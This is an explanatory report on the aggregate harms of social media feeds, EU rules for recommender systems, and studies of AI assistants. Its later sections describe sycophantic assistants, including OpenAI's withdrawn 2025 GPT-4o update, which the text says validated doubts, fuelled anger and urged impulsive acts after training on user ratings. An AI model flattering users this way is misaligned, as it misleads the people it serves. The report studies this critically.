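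By this measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would be better off if the product didn't exist. They keep using it because others do, and the most common reason they gave was fear of missing out. The difference between being paid $55 and paying $24 is $79, which in the researchers' framework is roughly what it costs an average user to be off TikTok when everyone else is on it. When asked the same questions about maps apps, the students wanted the apps to exist, so they weren't just expressing a dislike of phones or technology companies.

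Experiments that pay individuals to quit may therefore understate how much well-being would improve if everyone left together. However, the students were predicting their preferences and could be wrong about how they would feel. A month without an app on one campus is also quite different from a world without it. On average, the students gave the mass deactivation of Instagram only about a 45% chance of going ahead.

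### Evidence from whole communities

Researchers can get closer to the effect on a society by comparing places that received a technology at different times. When a whole community gets the technology at once, the comparison includes at least some of the effects that people there have on each other.

Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other US colleges in stages before opening to the public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined its arrival dates at 775 colleges with national surveys of student health. After Facebook arrived at a college, an index of poor mental health among students rose by 0.085 standard deviations, equivalent to an increase of about 2 percentage points in the share with depression, from a baseline of 25%. The effect grew the longer students had access, at least over the first few terms.

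This is probably the best community-level evidence, because students joined quickly and had few similar sites to use. But Facebook in 2004 was a much simpler product than today's feeds. The survey also relied largely on students' self-reports, and other age groups might react differently.

The estimate is also no larger than the gain in well-being of about 0.09 standard deviations among people paid to leave Facebook in 2018. The two figures measure different things more than a decade apart, so their similarity may be a coincidence, but it does not support the idea that the effect on a community is several times the effect on an individual.

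The evidence on politics covers much larger areas, but it's about internet access in general. In *The Hostile Audience*, Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar (2015) compared US states whose laws made it more or less expensive to lay cables on public land. Using surveys from 2004 and 2008, they estimate that hostility between partisans would have been about 2 percentage points higher if every state had adopted the least restrictive rules. Because the laws vary by state, the comparison effectively has only 48 data points, though using differences in terrain gave similar results. They also measured hostility by how people felt about the presidential candidates, which may not match how they felt about ordinary voters.

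Melnikov (2023), in *Mobile Internet and Political Polarization*, studied the arrival of 3G, the first mobile network that let people browse the web freely on their phones. He used polls of about 1.77 million Americans from 2008 to 2017. After 3G reached a ZIP code, Democrats there became more liberal and Republicans became more conservative. The older 2G network, which carried calls and texts, did not have this effect, so online content is a more likely cause than phones themselves. But the results were weaker and less reliable in Republican counties, where residents' stated views became more liberal in some later years.

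*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2020) found that a typical regional expansion of 3G across 116 countries between 2008 and 2017 reduced confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%. In Europe, where the expansion was larger, governing parties lost 4.7 points of vote share, while right-wing populists gained 4.6 and left-wing populists gained 3.6. *Mobile Internet and the Rise of Communitarian Politics* also found, using data from 82,094 municipalities in 20 European countries, that mobile internet increased support for nationalist parties.

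These effects are large compared with those in feed experiments, but it isn't clear how much of them is harm. Guriev and colleagues found that 3G helped people learn about real corruption, and losing confidence in a corrupt government is a reasonable response. 3G brought news sites, messaging and games as well as social media, so the results don't isolate the effect of ranking algorithms.

Comparing places that got 3G early with places that got it late also misses anything that changes everywhere at once. If politicians across the country become ruder because of Twitter, voters without 3G hear them too. A platform outage does cut everyone off together, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues list outages as a possible source of evidence. But outages usually last hours, which is too short to undo opinions that took years to form.

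### The case against a large effect

Because of their problems, individual trials can't rule out a large effect on society, but that doesn't make one likely. Feedback can dampen an effect as well as amplify it, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge. Melnikov found a possible example. In Republican ZIP codes where people visited many misinformation sites, residents became more conservative after 3G arrived. But where such sites were popular in the rest of the county, Republican ZIP codes became more liberal, possibly because people were reacting against their neighbours.

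Individual trials can also overestimate effects. Experiments found that fact-checking notes like X's Community Notes work well on the people who see them. But researchers who modelled how false posts spread predicted that the notes would barely change how many people saw the posts, because influential accounts spread the posts widely before a note appears. Later observations confirmed that the notes were too slow to limit that spread.

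The timing also makes it harder to argue that social media is the main cause of polarisation. Lelkes and colleagues wrote in 2015 that American partisans had been growing more hostile to each other for 50 years, and Facebook had existed for only the last eleven. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), cited by Melnikov, found that the ideological gap had grown mainly among people less likely to be active internet users. Social media might still have affected those people indirectly, through television or politicians, but that explanation needs separate evidence.

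If platforms had a strong effect of their own, similar platforms should also have similar effects across countries. Guriev and colleagues found that the spread of 3G mobile internet lowered approval of the government in most places, had no effect where the state censored the internet, and raised approval in the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland. They measured approval rather than polarisation, so the evidence is only indirect, but it suggests that a country's existing politics can determine even the direction of an effect.

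The gap between Americans' feelings toward the two parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, or 12 degrees over two decades. Stray and colleagues narrowed it by 1.5 degrees in their trial. For feeds to account for all 12 degrees, their effect on society would have to be eight times the effect in the trial, a larger multiple than the voting experiments found. To account for a quarter of the growth, it would have to be only twice as large. This calculation is crude, partly because the trial didn't compare existing feeds with no feed at all. But it suggests that feeds could plausibly have made a moderate contribution, while the claim that they were the main cause requires much stronger assumptions.

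### What would count against a large effect

Bak-Coleman and colleagues are right that a null result from scattered individuals doesn't rule out a large effect on society. But if someone dismissed every null result this way and accepted every positive one, no evidence could change their mind. To be scientific, the claim that feeds have a large effect has to make a prediction that could prove false.

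The claim that friends amplify the effect is the easiest to test. Researchers could give a new feed to everyone in some communities and to only a few people in others. If the people who got the feed changed by the same amount in both kinds of community, s in the model above would be close to zero. Group-level trials on teenagers' mental health are already under way.

If hysteresis is at work, a feed should affect newcomers more than people who have used one for years. If researchers gave new users different feeds from their first day, followed them for several years, and found no difference in their attitudes, the claim that short trials had missed a slow effect would be hard to defend.

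The hardest claim to test is that feeds change a whole country's politicians and news outlets, because even a trial on entire towns would leave those unchanged. But platforms sometimes change their ranking for everyone. If a platform stopped rewarding hostile posts, and politicians were just as rude two years later both there and elsewhere, that would be evidence against the claim. It would not be decisive, because politicians might keep habits they formed under the old ranking.

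## How EU law came to regulate feeds by number of users

EU lawmakers decided how to regulate feeds before researchers had published most of this evidence. In 2022 they adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA), which gives an online platform extra duties once it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A year later, the European Parliament tried to add the feeds of the largest social media platforms to the AI Act's high-risk list. The attempt failed, so a feed's audience size affects its duties under the DSA but not its tier under the AI Act.

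### Parliament's attempt to list feeds as high-risk

On 14 June 2023, the European Parliament (2023) adopted its amendments to the draft AI Act. Amendment 740 added an entry to Annex III, under democratic processes, for AI that helps a social media platform choose which "user-generated content" to show each person. The entry applied only to platforms that the DSA classes as very large. Green lawmakers had proposed the idea, according to the journalist Bertuzzi (2024) in *EU’s AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions*. Neither the Commission's original draft nor the member states' version had such an entry, according to a comparison by FEDMA, a trade body for data-driven marketing.

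Parliament's main reason for the amendment was scale. In the recital that explains it, Parliament starts from the number of people who use these platforms and argues that the platforms can strongly influence online safety, public opinion and elections. The entry it proposed combined a use with a number of users, whereas the other entries in Annex III describe a use, however many people it affects.

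The amendment left out smaller platforms and streaming services that recommend films from their own catalogue. Under Parliament's draft of Article 6, even a listed system was high-risk only if it also posed a significant risk of harm. A platform could have told the authorities that its feed posed no such risk, and they would have had three months to object.

However, Parliament's definition of significant risk included how long the effects last and whether they can reach "a plurality of persons". A regulator could have used this to argue that a slight but lasting effect on millions of users was significant.

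High-risk status would have brought requirements on data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. These were the weakest part of the proposal, because they suit systems such as hiring tools, where the main worry is a wrong decision. A feed can do harm by accurately predicting which clip will keep somebody awake. Better documentation would have helped investigators, but none of these requirements sets a limit on lost sleep or hostility.

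### The case against listing feeds

CCIA Europe, an association of computer, communications and internet companies, set out the industry's objections in its position paper *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023). It argued that recommender systems merely personalise what people see and pose no significant risk in themselves, and that a provider's size has no bearing on the risk from a system, which "is either high-risk, or it is not".

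The claim about size is wrong for aggregate harm. If a feed makes each user slightly more anxious, it does about a hundred times as much harm with 100 million users as with one million. CCIA Europe would have had a point if Parliament's amendment had measured size by the company's staff or revenue, but it used the platform's number of users.

DOT Europe's *Open Letter on AI Act Trilogues* (2023), which the internet industry group sent to the negotiators that October, made a better argument against user counts. It objected that similar criteria for general-purpose AI "do not capture output risks". A user count can't distinguish a friendly knitting forum from a feed full of abuse, but this only shows that regulators need to know what a system does as well as how many people use it.

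The strongest objection was that the DSA already covered the problem. CCIA Europe pointed out that the DSA required very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks from their recommender systems, and that only the Commission enforced those duties. A second set of rules might conflict with the first. It could also slow improvements to the systems that platforms use to show children suitable material and limit malicious activity.

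DOT Europe went further and wrote that the DSA "adequately regulates VLOP recommender systems" (VLOPs are very large online platforms). It was too early to know this. Three months earlier, CCIA Europe had argued that the DSA was still too new for anyone to enforce effectively. That was a decent reason to wait before adding more rules, but it didn't show that the existing ones worked.

The negotiators dropped the amendment. They kept the neighbouring entry on AI intended to influence votes, although CCIA Europe had asked them to delete that too.

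### Whether some feeds could still be high-risk

A feed might still get onto the list indirectly. Annex III lists employment, including "access to self-employment", and Bertuzzi reports doubts about whether this vague wording covers social media. The argument would presumably be that people who make videos for a living depend on the feed for their audience, so the feed controls their access to work.

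The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 read the employment area broadly. Skadden notes that software for writing job descriptions can count as a recruitment system, and that decisions about pay, promotion and shifts can all count as work-related decisions. Such decisions have to be significant, which excludes things like who gets which office. For a video maker, losing most of their audience would probably be significant. But the company offers its feed to entertain viewers, not to hire or manage video makers, so the intended-purpose test is again an obstacle to treating the feed as an employment system.

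If a court accepted the argument anyway, the platform couldn't avoid high-risk status by showing that each ranking decision matters very little, because the exemption for systems that don't materially influence a decision is unavailable to systems that profile people. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* confirms this limit on the exemption.

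Nannini (2025), in *From Categorical to Contextual*, argues that the treatment of profiling confuses processing someone's data with influencing their behaviour, and that it rewards companies for choosing opaque systems that don't profile over transparent ones that do. He would interpret the exemption using four factors: how much weight the system's output has in a decision, whether the outcome is reversible, how transparent the system is, and how much control the user has. This seems fairer to a harmless shopping recommender. But the number of people affected is not one of the factors, so a feed with a tiny effect on everybody could easily qualify for the exemption.

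The self-employment argument would also be an odd way to protect viewers. A platform that had to treat its feed as an employment system would probably focus on whether the feed was fair to video makers, and a feed that was fair to them could still keep viewers up too late.

### How the DSA counts users

The DSA regulates services regardless of what their users do with them. Schwemer (2021) notes in *Recommender Systems in the EU* that the Commission's 2020 proposal contained the EU's first legal definition of a recommender system. The definition covers any automated system that an online platform uses to suggest information to users or to decide the order or prominence of what they see. An online platform is a service that stores material for its users and makes it public. The strictest duties apply once a service has 45 million monthly users, roughly one in ten people in the EU.

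Netflix and Spotify fell outside the proposal because they supply the content themselves. Yet Netflix said in 2015 that its recommender system influenced about 80% of the hours people streamed, while YouTube's figure in 2018 was 70% of viewing time. Schwemer considers the distinction reasonable because nobody vets user uploads the way Netflix vets its catalogue. That is a good reason if the concern is extremist videos but a poor one if it is sleep, since a well-made drama can keep people up at least as late as an amateur video.

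Monthly user counts are also a crude measure of reach, because they ignore how long people stay. Suppose 44 million people use one app for two hours a day, and 46 million use another for five minutes. People spend 88 million hours a day on the first app and less than 4 million on the second, but only the second is over the threshold. Counting monthly users therefore works better for harms that come from tiny shifts across many people than for harms that come from one person's repeated exposure.

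A platform can dominate a small country and still have too few users across the EU to reach the threshold. If everyone in Denmark got their news from the same local network, it would have only about six million users, less than a seventh of the number required. Its feed could still affect a Danish election far more than a larger platform's could.

Civil society groups wanted the rules on recommender systems to cover every online platform. Lawmakers kept the user threshold but asked for an early review so that they could change it if necessary, and the European Commission (2025) reported on it in November 2025. The AI Act amendments of July 2026 still used a threshold of 45 million users. The threshold's main advantage is that a company can predict when it will apply, which would be much harder with a test such as influence on public opinion.

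### What the largest platforms have to do

Under Article 34 of the DSA, very large platforms must regularly assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including their recommender systems. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) groups these risks into four categories:

- the spread of illegal content
- effects on fundamental rights
- harm to democratic processes and public security
- harm to public health, children and mental well-being, and gender-based violence

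The list does not include polarisation or lost time by name. Polarisation fits best under democratic processes, since the DSA refers to negative effects on "civic discourse", and lost sleep fits under health.

The Commission's proposal covered effects on health, children and elections under the heading of "manipulation", as *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes. The final law is broader in a way that matters for aggregate harm. Recital 83 refers to the "design, functioning or use" of a service and mentions manipulation only as one possibility, so a feed can pose a systemic risk even if it deceives nobody and works exactly as designed.

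The recital's wording on health is less helpful. It mentions public health, which ought to include slight effects on a large population. But on well-being it refers to "serious negative consequences to a person's physical and mental wellbeing", which is close to the AI Act's test of significant harm to an individual. If 100 million people each lost ten minutes of sleep because of a feed, the platform could reply that nobody had suffered seriously, and the Commission would have to make its case under public health instead.

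Article 35 requires platforms to reduce the risks they find, which they can do by testing and changing their algorithms or by redesigning the features around them. Other articles require them to explain how their recommender systems work and to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. Platforms must also disclose the design, logic and testing of these systems to the authorities and undergo audits.

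The proposal would also give vetted researchers access to data on systemic risks. This access could matter a great deal, because most experiments on feeds depended on either a platform's cooperation or browser extensions that missed what people saw on their phones.

*Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* (2023), a study of public attitudes to recommender systems, calls the DSA's requirements for these systems "weak and limited in their scope". For example, users have to choose the option without profiling, and most people keep the default, as most participants in the experiment on X had done.

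Even if more people switched, the experiments on Meta's platforms and X suggest they might not become less polarised, though they might spend less time scrolling.

A stronger rule would turn profiling off unless the user asked for it. The EU's data protection supervisor recommended this while lawmakers were considering the DSA, but they didn't adopt it. Ireland's media regulator later proposed a similar default for social media video platforms. In People vs Big Tech's *Letter to Commissioner Breton*, eighteen civil society organisations urged the Commission not to block the Irish plan and to recommend it as a way to reduce risk under Article 35.

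This default would affect far more people than an option in a menu. If one country introduced it, researchers could compare that country with its neighbours to learn something about the effect of changing nearly everyone's feed at once. But the evidence so far gives little reason to expect a large fall in polarisation. Feeds without profiling might also make it harder for people to find things they value, and a regulator would have to count that loss too.

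### Who enforces the duties

The Commission itself enforces the extra duties of very large platforms. According to *Recommender systems research under the EU’s Digital Services Act and AI Act* (Vinagre, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2024), it gets technical help from the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which assesses platforms, supports investigations and does its own research. This gives the Commission more expertise than an ordinary consumer authority would have, but it still has to decide which risks justify a case.

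In April 2024, the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite's rewards mechanism because of its potentially addictive design and its effects on children. The Commission didn't need to show that any particular video was illegal, so the DSA can apply to the design of a service. A rewards scheme is fairly easy to regulate, though, because a company can remove it without changing the rest of the app. It's harder to say what a company should remove from a ranking algorithm that combines dozens of predictions.

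The Commission has also published guidelines on how very large platforms should reduce risks to elections. But guidance is only useful if platforms expect the Commission to act when they ignore it. In *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, Szymielewicz (2026) lists the enforcer's risk aversion among the obstacles to changing large platforms' feeds, and describes the problem as political as well as legal.

### The Swedish critique

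The most direct criticism of this system from inside an EU government is *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium). The agency focuses on harms that arise when millions of people repeatedly use lawful products. It divides them into risks to the information people share, to how they interpret information, and to how they behave.

Kommerskollegium accepts that the DSA recognises such risks but objects that the law contains no "enforceable thresholds" at which a regulator must act on slow damage from lawful content. It gives the example of "SkinnyTok", a trend of videos promoting extreme thinness. Someone who pauses on a weight-loss video may see increasingly extreme ones, and less medical advice or material about recovery. Each video can be legal. The DSA requires a platform to assess and reduce the risk but doesn't specify how many such videos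 in a row are too many.

The agency also complains that societal risks have "no single regulatory owner". Product-safety authorities check products and platform regulators supervise services, but nobody is responsible for the long-term effect on society. This is somewhat overstated for the largest feeds, because the Commission enforces the DSA against very large platforms, and since July 2026 its AI Office has also supervised the AI systems built into them.

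The complaint is fairer for services below the threshold and for harm that several services cause together. A platform has to assess risks that stem from its own service. If several apps each shorten a teenager's sleep by a few minutes, each company can truthfully report a small effect, and none has to add up the effects.

Kommerskollegium compares this with the history of European chemicals law, which at first dealt with particular substances and isolated hazards. Lawmakers later adopted a broader system, REACH, partly because people are repeatedly exposed to many chemicals at once. The comparison is useful for understanding combined exposure, but scientists can often measure a chemical in blood or water, and there is no similar test for how much of a voter's hostility came from Facebook.

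The agency's evidence is weaker than its legal analysis. The agency argues that the evidence for these risks is stronger than people often acknowledge, and cites the 61-million-person voting experiment. That experiment shows platforms can change behaviour, but not that engagement ranking harms society. In a footnote, the agency concedes that researchers still disagree about the size and importance of filter bubbles, in which people mostly see material that matches their existing views.

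For Kommerskollegium, the remaining question is whether the effects are large and lasting enough to justify regulation. This is a fair description of the research on feeds, and it also explains why the DSA has no thresholds for the size or duration of effects. Kommerskollegium asks the EU to treat engagement ranking and addictive design as core systemic risks under the existing DSA, and to improve data access and enforcement. It doesn't propose thresholds of its own or new legislation.

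### Whether thresholds would work better

Suppose the DSA required a platform to change its ranking if a less hostile version reduced affective polarisation by at least 0.02 standard deviations. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a change that small would take about 39,000 people in each group of an experiment, which is easy for a company with 45 million users.

A trial on scattered users could still miss the effects they have on each other, and a short one could miss effects that take years. The result would also depend on which alternative ranking the company tested, so a company that wanted to pass could choose one it expected to make little difference. And a change of 0.02 in lawful feelings would not be a harm in itself.

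Surveys wouldn't solve this. DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* (2026) cites a 2024 European Parliament survey of young people, in which 76% said they had come across disinformation or fake news in the past week. Some respondents may have misjudged what they saw, and the survey can't show how much of it reached them because of the ranking. If a regulator set a maximum percentage, a platform could exceed it during an election without changing anything.

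Problems like these are the best argument for the DSA's broad duties. When nobody knows which harms will prove serious, a duty to look for them makes more sense than a fixed limit on one. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* points out that no single set of metrics will suit every recommender system. Nannini also favours the DSA's graduated approach over the AI Act's all-or-nothing categories. A broad duty can adapt as evidence improves, while a number in a statute might remain long after researchers find a better measure.

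The drawback is that the company has a lot of influence over the result. It chooses what to measure in its assessment and has an interest in finding its feed harmless. An auditor can check whether the company did what it said it would, but without an agreed standard it's harder to show that the company did too little. A cautious regulator will therefore tend to pursue illegal content and unusual features, where it is more likely to win.

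Broad duties seem to be the better choice for polarisation, at least for now, but the case for them is weaker for attention. Platforms already measure how long people use them, and a regulator could require them to offer a tool for limiting that time which performs about as well in a trial as the one in the *Digital Addiction* experiment. That standard would be enforceable, and users would still set their own limits.

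Szymielewicz suggests making social media interoperable as another way to avoid an official limit on harmful content. Other companies could then offer their own ranking algorithms to a platform's users. No authority would have to choose the right ranking, because people could choose for themselves. But most people may not bother to choose, especially if the less divisive feeds are slightly less pleasant to use, as some were in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

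### Other laws that look at scale or influence

Other laws besides the DSA use size as a trigger. The EU's Digital Markets Act identifies "gatekeepers" by their turnover, market value and number of users, and restricts how they treat competitors. In the United States, a 2022 bill called the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act would have required platforms of certain sizes to assess and reduce risks, much as the DSA does. One German law instead requires certain platforms to meet standards for the diversity of their content.

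China regulates the influence of algorithms more directly than the EU does, as a matter of social stability and national security. Kommerskollegium rates China's capacity to deal with collective effects as high and the EU's as limited. Chinese authorities can intervene extensively against lawful content that they consider socially harmful, which EU regulators can hardly do. The same power lets the state decide what the public should think, a risk when a government treats shifts in opinion as harms in themselves. Kommerskollegium calls the Chinese system incompatible with democratic values and due process.

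In the United States, free-speech law makes lawful content hard to regulate, so state authorities and private plaintiffs mostly accuse platforms of deceptive or addictive design, especially where children are involved. This works best for harm caused by one person's repeated exposure. A teenager made ill by compulsive use has a reason to sue, but someone who loses ten minutes of sleep a night does not.

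## Repeated use of an assistant by one person

Most research on small effects that build up is about feeds, which have existed for much longer than general-purpose assistants. How much of it applies to assistants depends on how similar the two are. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that feeds and assistants go through the same cycle, although each step works differently in the two.

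| Step | Feed | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Observe the user | Clicks, follows, reactions and time spent on a post | Requests, corrections, personal disclosures and return visits |
| Infer something | What the user will probably engage with | The user's goals, beliefs and circumstances |
| Adapt | Select and order existing posts | Write explanations, questions and advice for this user |
| Observe again | The user's next choices change the ranking | The user's reply changes the next answer, and memory may carry it into later conversations |

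Li and colleagues suspect that the cycle is tighter for an assistant. A feed can only choose among existing posts, but an assistant can write a new argument that answers the objection a user has just made. People also tell an assistant what they want or fear, while a feed has only their clicks to go on. If the assistant has a memory, something a user mentions on Monday can affect the advice they get on Friday. And because people use one assistant for work, shopping and relationships, a wrong inference about them in one area can affect its responses in the others.

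Someone might keep asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply could be sympathetic, plausible and free of prohibited content, so a reviewer who checked the replies one at a time would see nothing wrong. Over many conversations, though, the assistant might keep offering the explanations this user accepts, until the user finds it hard to consider any other.

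Li and colleagues argue that harms that depend on a history of use are underestimated because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They call this "trajectory neglect". These harms have no single event to draw attention to them. They are also hard to attribute, since a person who becomes more isolated while using an assistant may be using it because they are isolated. Outsiders can't easily look for them either, because private conversations, unlike public posts, are usually visible only to the user and the provider.

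The thesis is mainly a warning against concluding that a year of an assistant's answers is safe because a company sampled some and found them all acceptable. But it doesn't follow that a year of such answers is dangerous, since repetition also helps people learn a language or get over a fear of flying. Li and colleagues call the tighter cycle a hypothesis, and they say the comparison with social media gives researchers something to investigate but doesn't show that assistants do harm.

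### Whether assistants personalise their answers

Kommerskollegium, the Swedish trade agency, states in a footnote that large language models, unlike recommender systems, don't personalise their outputs and give broadly similar responses to everyone. If that were true, an assistant could hardly lead one person step by step into their own version of events, and the main worry would be that everyone gets the same slant.

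The footnote is wrong about current products. OpenAI was already discussing the effects of "user memory" in ChatGPT in May 2025. A year later, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) described assistants that increasingly recall people's preferences, past decisions and emotional states from one conversation to the next. Even an assistant with no memory bases each reply on what the user has said so far in the conversation, so a husband and wife who each describe the same argument will probably get different advice.

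The agency is more accurate about the underlying model. Li and colleagues distinguish between adapting within a conversation, looking up stored information about a user, and changing the model's parameters, the numbers that a company sets by training it. Many users can share the same parameters and still get personal answers through the first two methods. Kommerskollegium also notes that feedback takes much longer to affect a language model than a recommender system, because engagement data can change the model only when the company retrains it. This is true of the parameters, but feedback within a conversation takes effect in seconds. Slow feedback can also cause serious problems, as it did at OpenAI in April 2025.

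### OpenAI's withdrawn update

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

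OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on various measures. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company thinks the new reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Memory also made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

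OpenAI's tests before launch didn't catch the model's sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched the model because of the positive results from users.

Asking people to rate single answers is a poor way to find this fault, because they may like an answer for flattering them. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in feedback on Claude, where users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. The researchers also found that a model Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more distorting ones.

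ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI didn't estimate how many people the update left worse off. The company fixed the problem within days of noticing it, which is an advantage of having one provider. But it noticed the problem because the change was large and sudden, and a gradual increase in flattery might have continued for much longer.

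### What flattery does in one conversation

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiments on sycophantic advice. The researchers first tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. They chose only posts where the forum had blamed the poster, so the human rate of siding with the poster was 0% by design. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

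They then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI for eight rounds. About half talked to a sycophantic version, which endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. This group rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who talked to a non-sycophantic version. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

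The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which about 1,600 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. It made no difference whether the researchers said the reply came from a person or an AI, so the AI Act's duty to disclose that a chatbot is a machine would probably not protect people from flattery. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic model more.

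These experiments measured people's intentions immediately after one exchange, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. The researchers also asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right.

A larger problem is that, in the imagined conflicts, the sycophantic replies were compared with replies that shared the forum's view that the user was in the wrong. Part of the difference may therefore come from the criticism rather than the flattery. In a separate study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic AI had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two teams measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. But together they suggest that an assistant that only stopped flattering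 people might do less good than one that sometimes disagreed with them.

### Three weeks of advice

To test whether the effects build up, Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one, or none. Those with an assistant were supposed to have twelve conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which thoughtless agreement could do damage.

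By the end, people with the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one, averaging 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale (0.20 standard deviations). They were also nearly as inclined to ask the assistant for advice as to ask friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's (0.19 standard deviations).

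These effects are several times the size of the 0.027 standard deviations by which the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced polarisation. But satisfaction and polarisation are different outcomes, and the trial that measured satisfaction used a strong intervention. Its researchers instructed the model to support whatever the user thought and then steered people toward questionable decisions. Someone who mostly asks an ordinary assistant about spreadsheets is exposed to a much weaker influence.

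The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly on three of the trial's four main outcomes: how well people felt that others understood them, how intellectually humble they were, and how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. The two groups also spent about the same amount of time with other people and reported similar well-being. The drop in social satisfaction appeared on an exploratory measure, so it needs replication more than a difference on a main outcome would.

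It's also unclear whether anything accumulated. Participants' stronger inclination to ask the assistant for advice appeared early and then persisted. This looks more like the user whose bad effects level off at 2 units than the one whose effects eventually pass 50, in the earlier example of an app whose effects partly wear off between sessions. Only participants' feeling that the assistant understood them kept growing, and it grew faster in the sycophantic group.

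But the trial could easily have missed a slower build-up. It lasted only three weeks, and the researchers cleared the chat history after every conversation, so the assistant couldn't draw on earlier ones. They also used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and newer assistants may flatter people more or less than it did.

A study by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that letting users choose how agreeable their assistant is wouldn't solve the problem. In the study, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and picked the one they would most like to keep talking to, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The participants chose after three brief chats and didn't know about any longer-term effects. The result also suggests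 that a company that removed the flattery might lose some users to a rival that kept it.

### Loneliness and dependence

The largest of the early trials on loneliness came from MIT and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a topic (personal, impersonal or anything they liked). The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it.

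An earlier version of the paper reported small advantages for the voice versions of the chatbot, and news stories or reviews based on it are out of date. In both versions of the paper, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers didn't randomise how long people used it. The analysis in the paper's first version adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation but not others. For example, a breakup in the second week might have made someone lonelier and also led them to talk to ChatGPT more.

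The trial also can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it, because every participant used it. Fang and colleagues asked participants to use it for at least five minutes a day, and they averaged 5.3 minutes. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. A null result at five minutes a day is only weak evidence about people who talk to a chatbot all evening.

Ibrahim and colleagues report that other recent trials also failed to find an effect on well-being over a few weeks. One of these, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), ran for 20 daily sessions. It adjusted the model's internal activity to make its replies more or less relationship-seeking, and also varied whether they were personalised. Another, by Luettgau and others, found that people readily follow an AI's personal advice but are no better off for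 it.

Some chatbots do seem to help. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised trial of Flourish, an app designed to improve students' well-being. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, presumably because students made friends, but it fell significantly faster among those with the app. They also became more resilient. They used the app about 3.5 days a week on average, although the researchers had asked for only two. Li and colleagues cite research by De Freitas and others in which, over a week, AI companions (chatbots that people treat as friends or partners) made users less lonely immediately after use.

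Flourish is a specialised product, so we can't infer much about ChatGPT from its effects on students. But the trial is decent evidence that regular conversations with a machine aren't harmful in themselves, and that their effects depend on how the product is designed.

The longest follow-up, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), is less encouraging. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, but only 439 of them answered a second survey about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, which the study links to less interaction with other people. The study corrected statistically for the kinds of people who dropped out, but such corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to check. It was also observational, and people whose friendships are falling apart may both feel worse and spend more time with an AI character.

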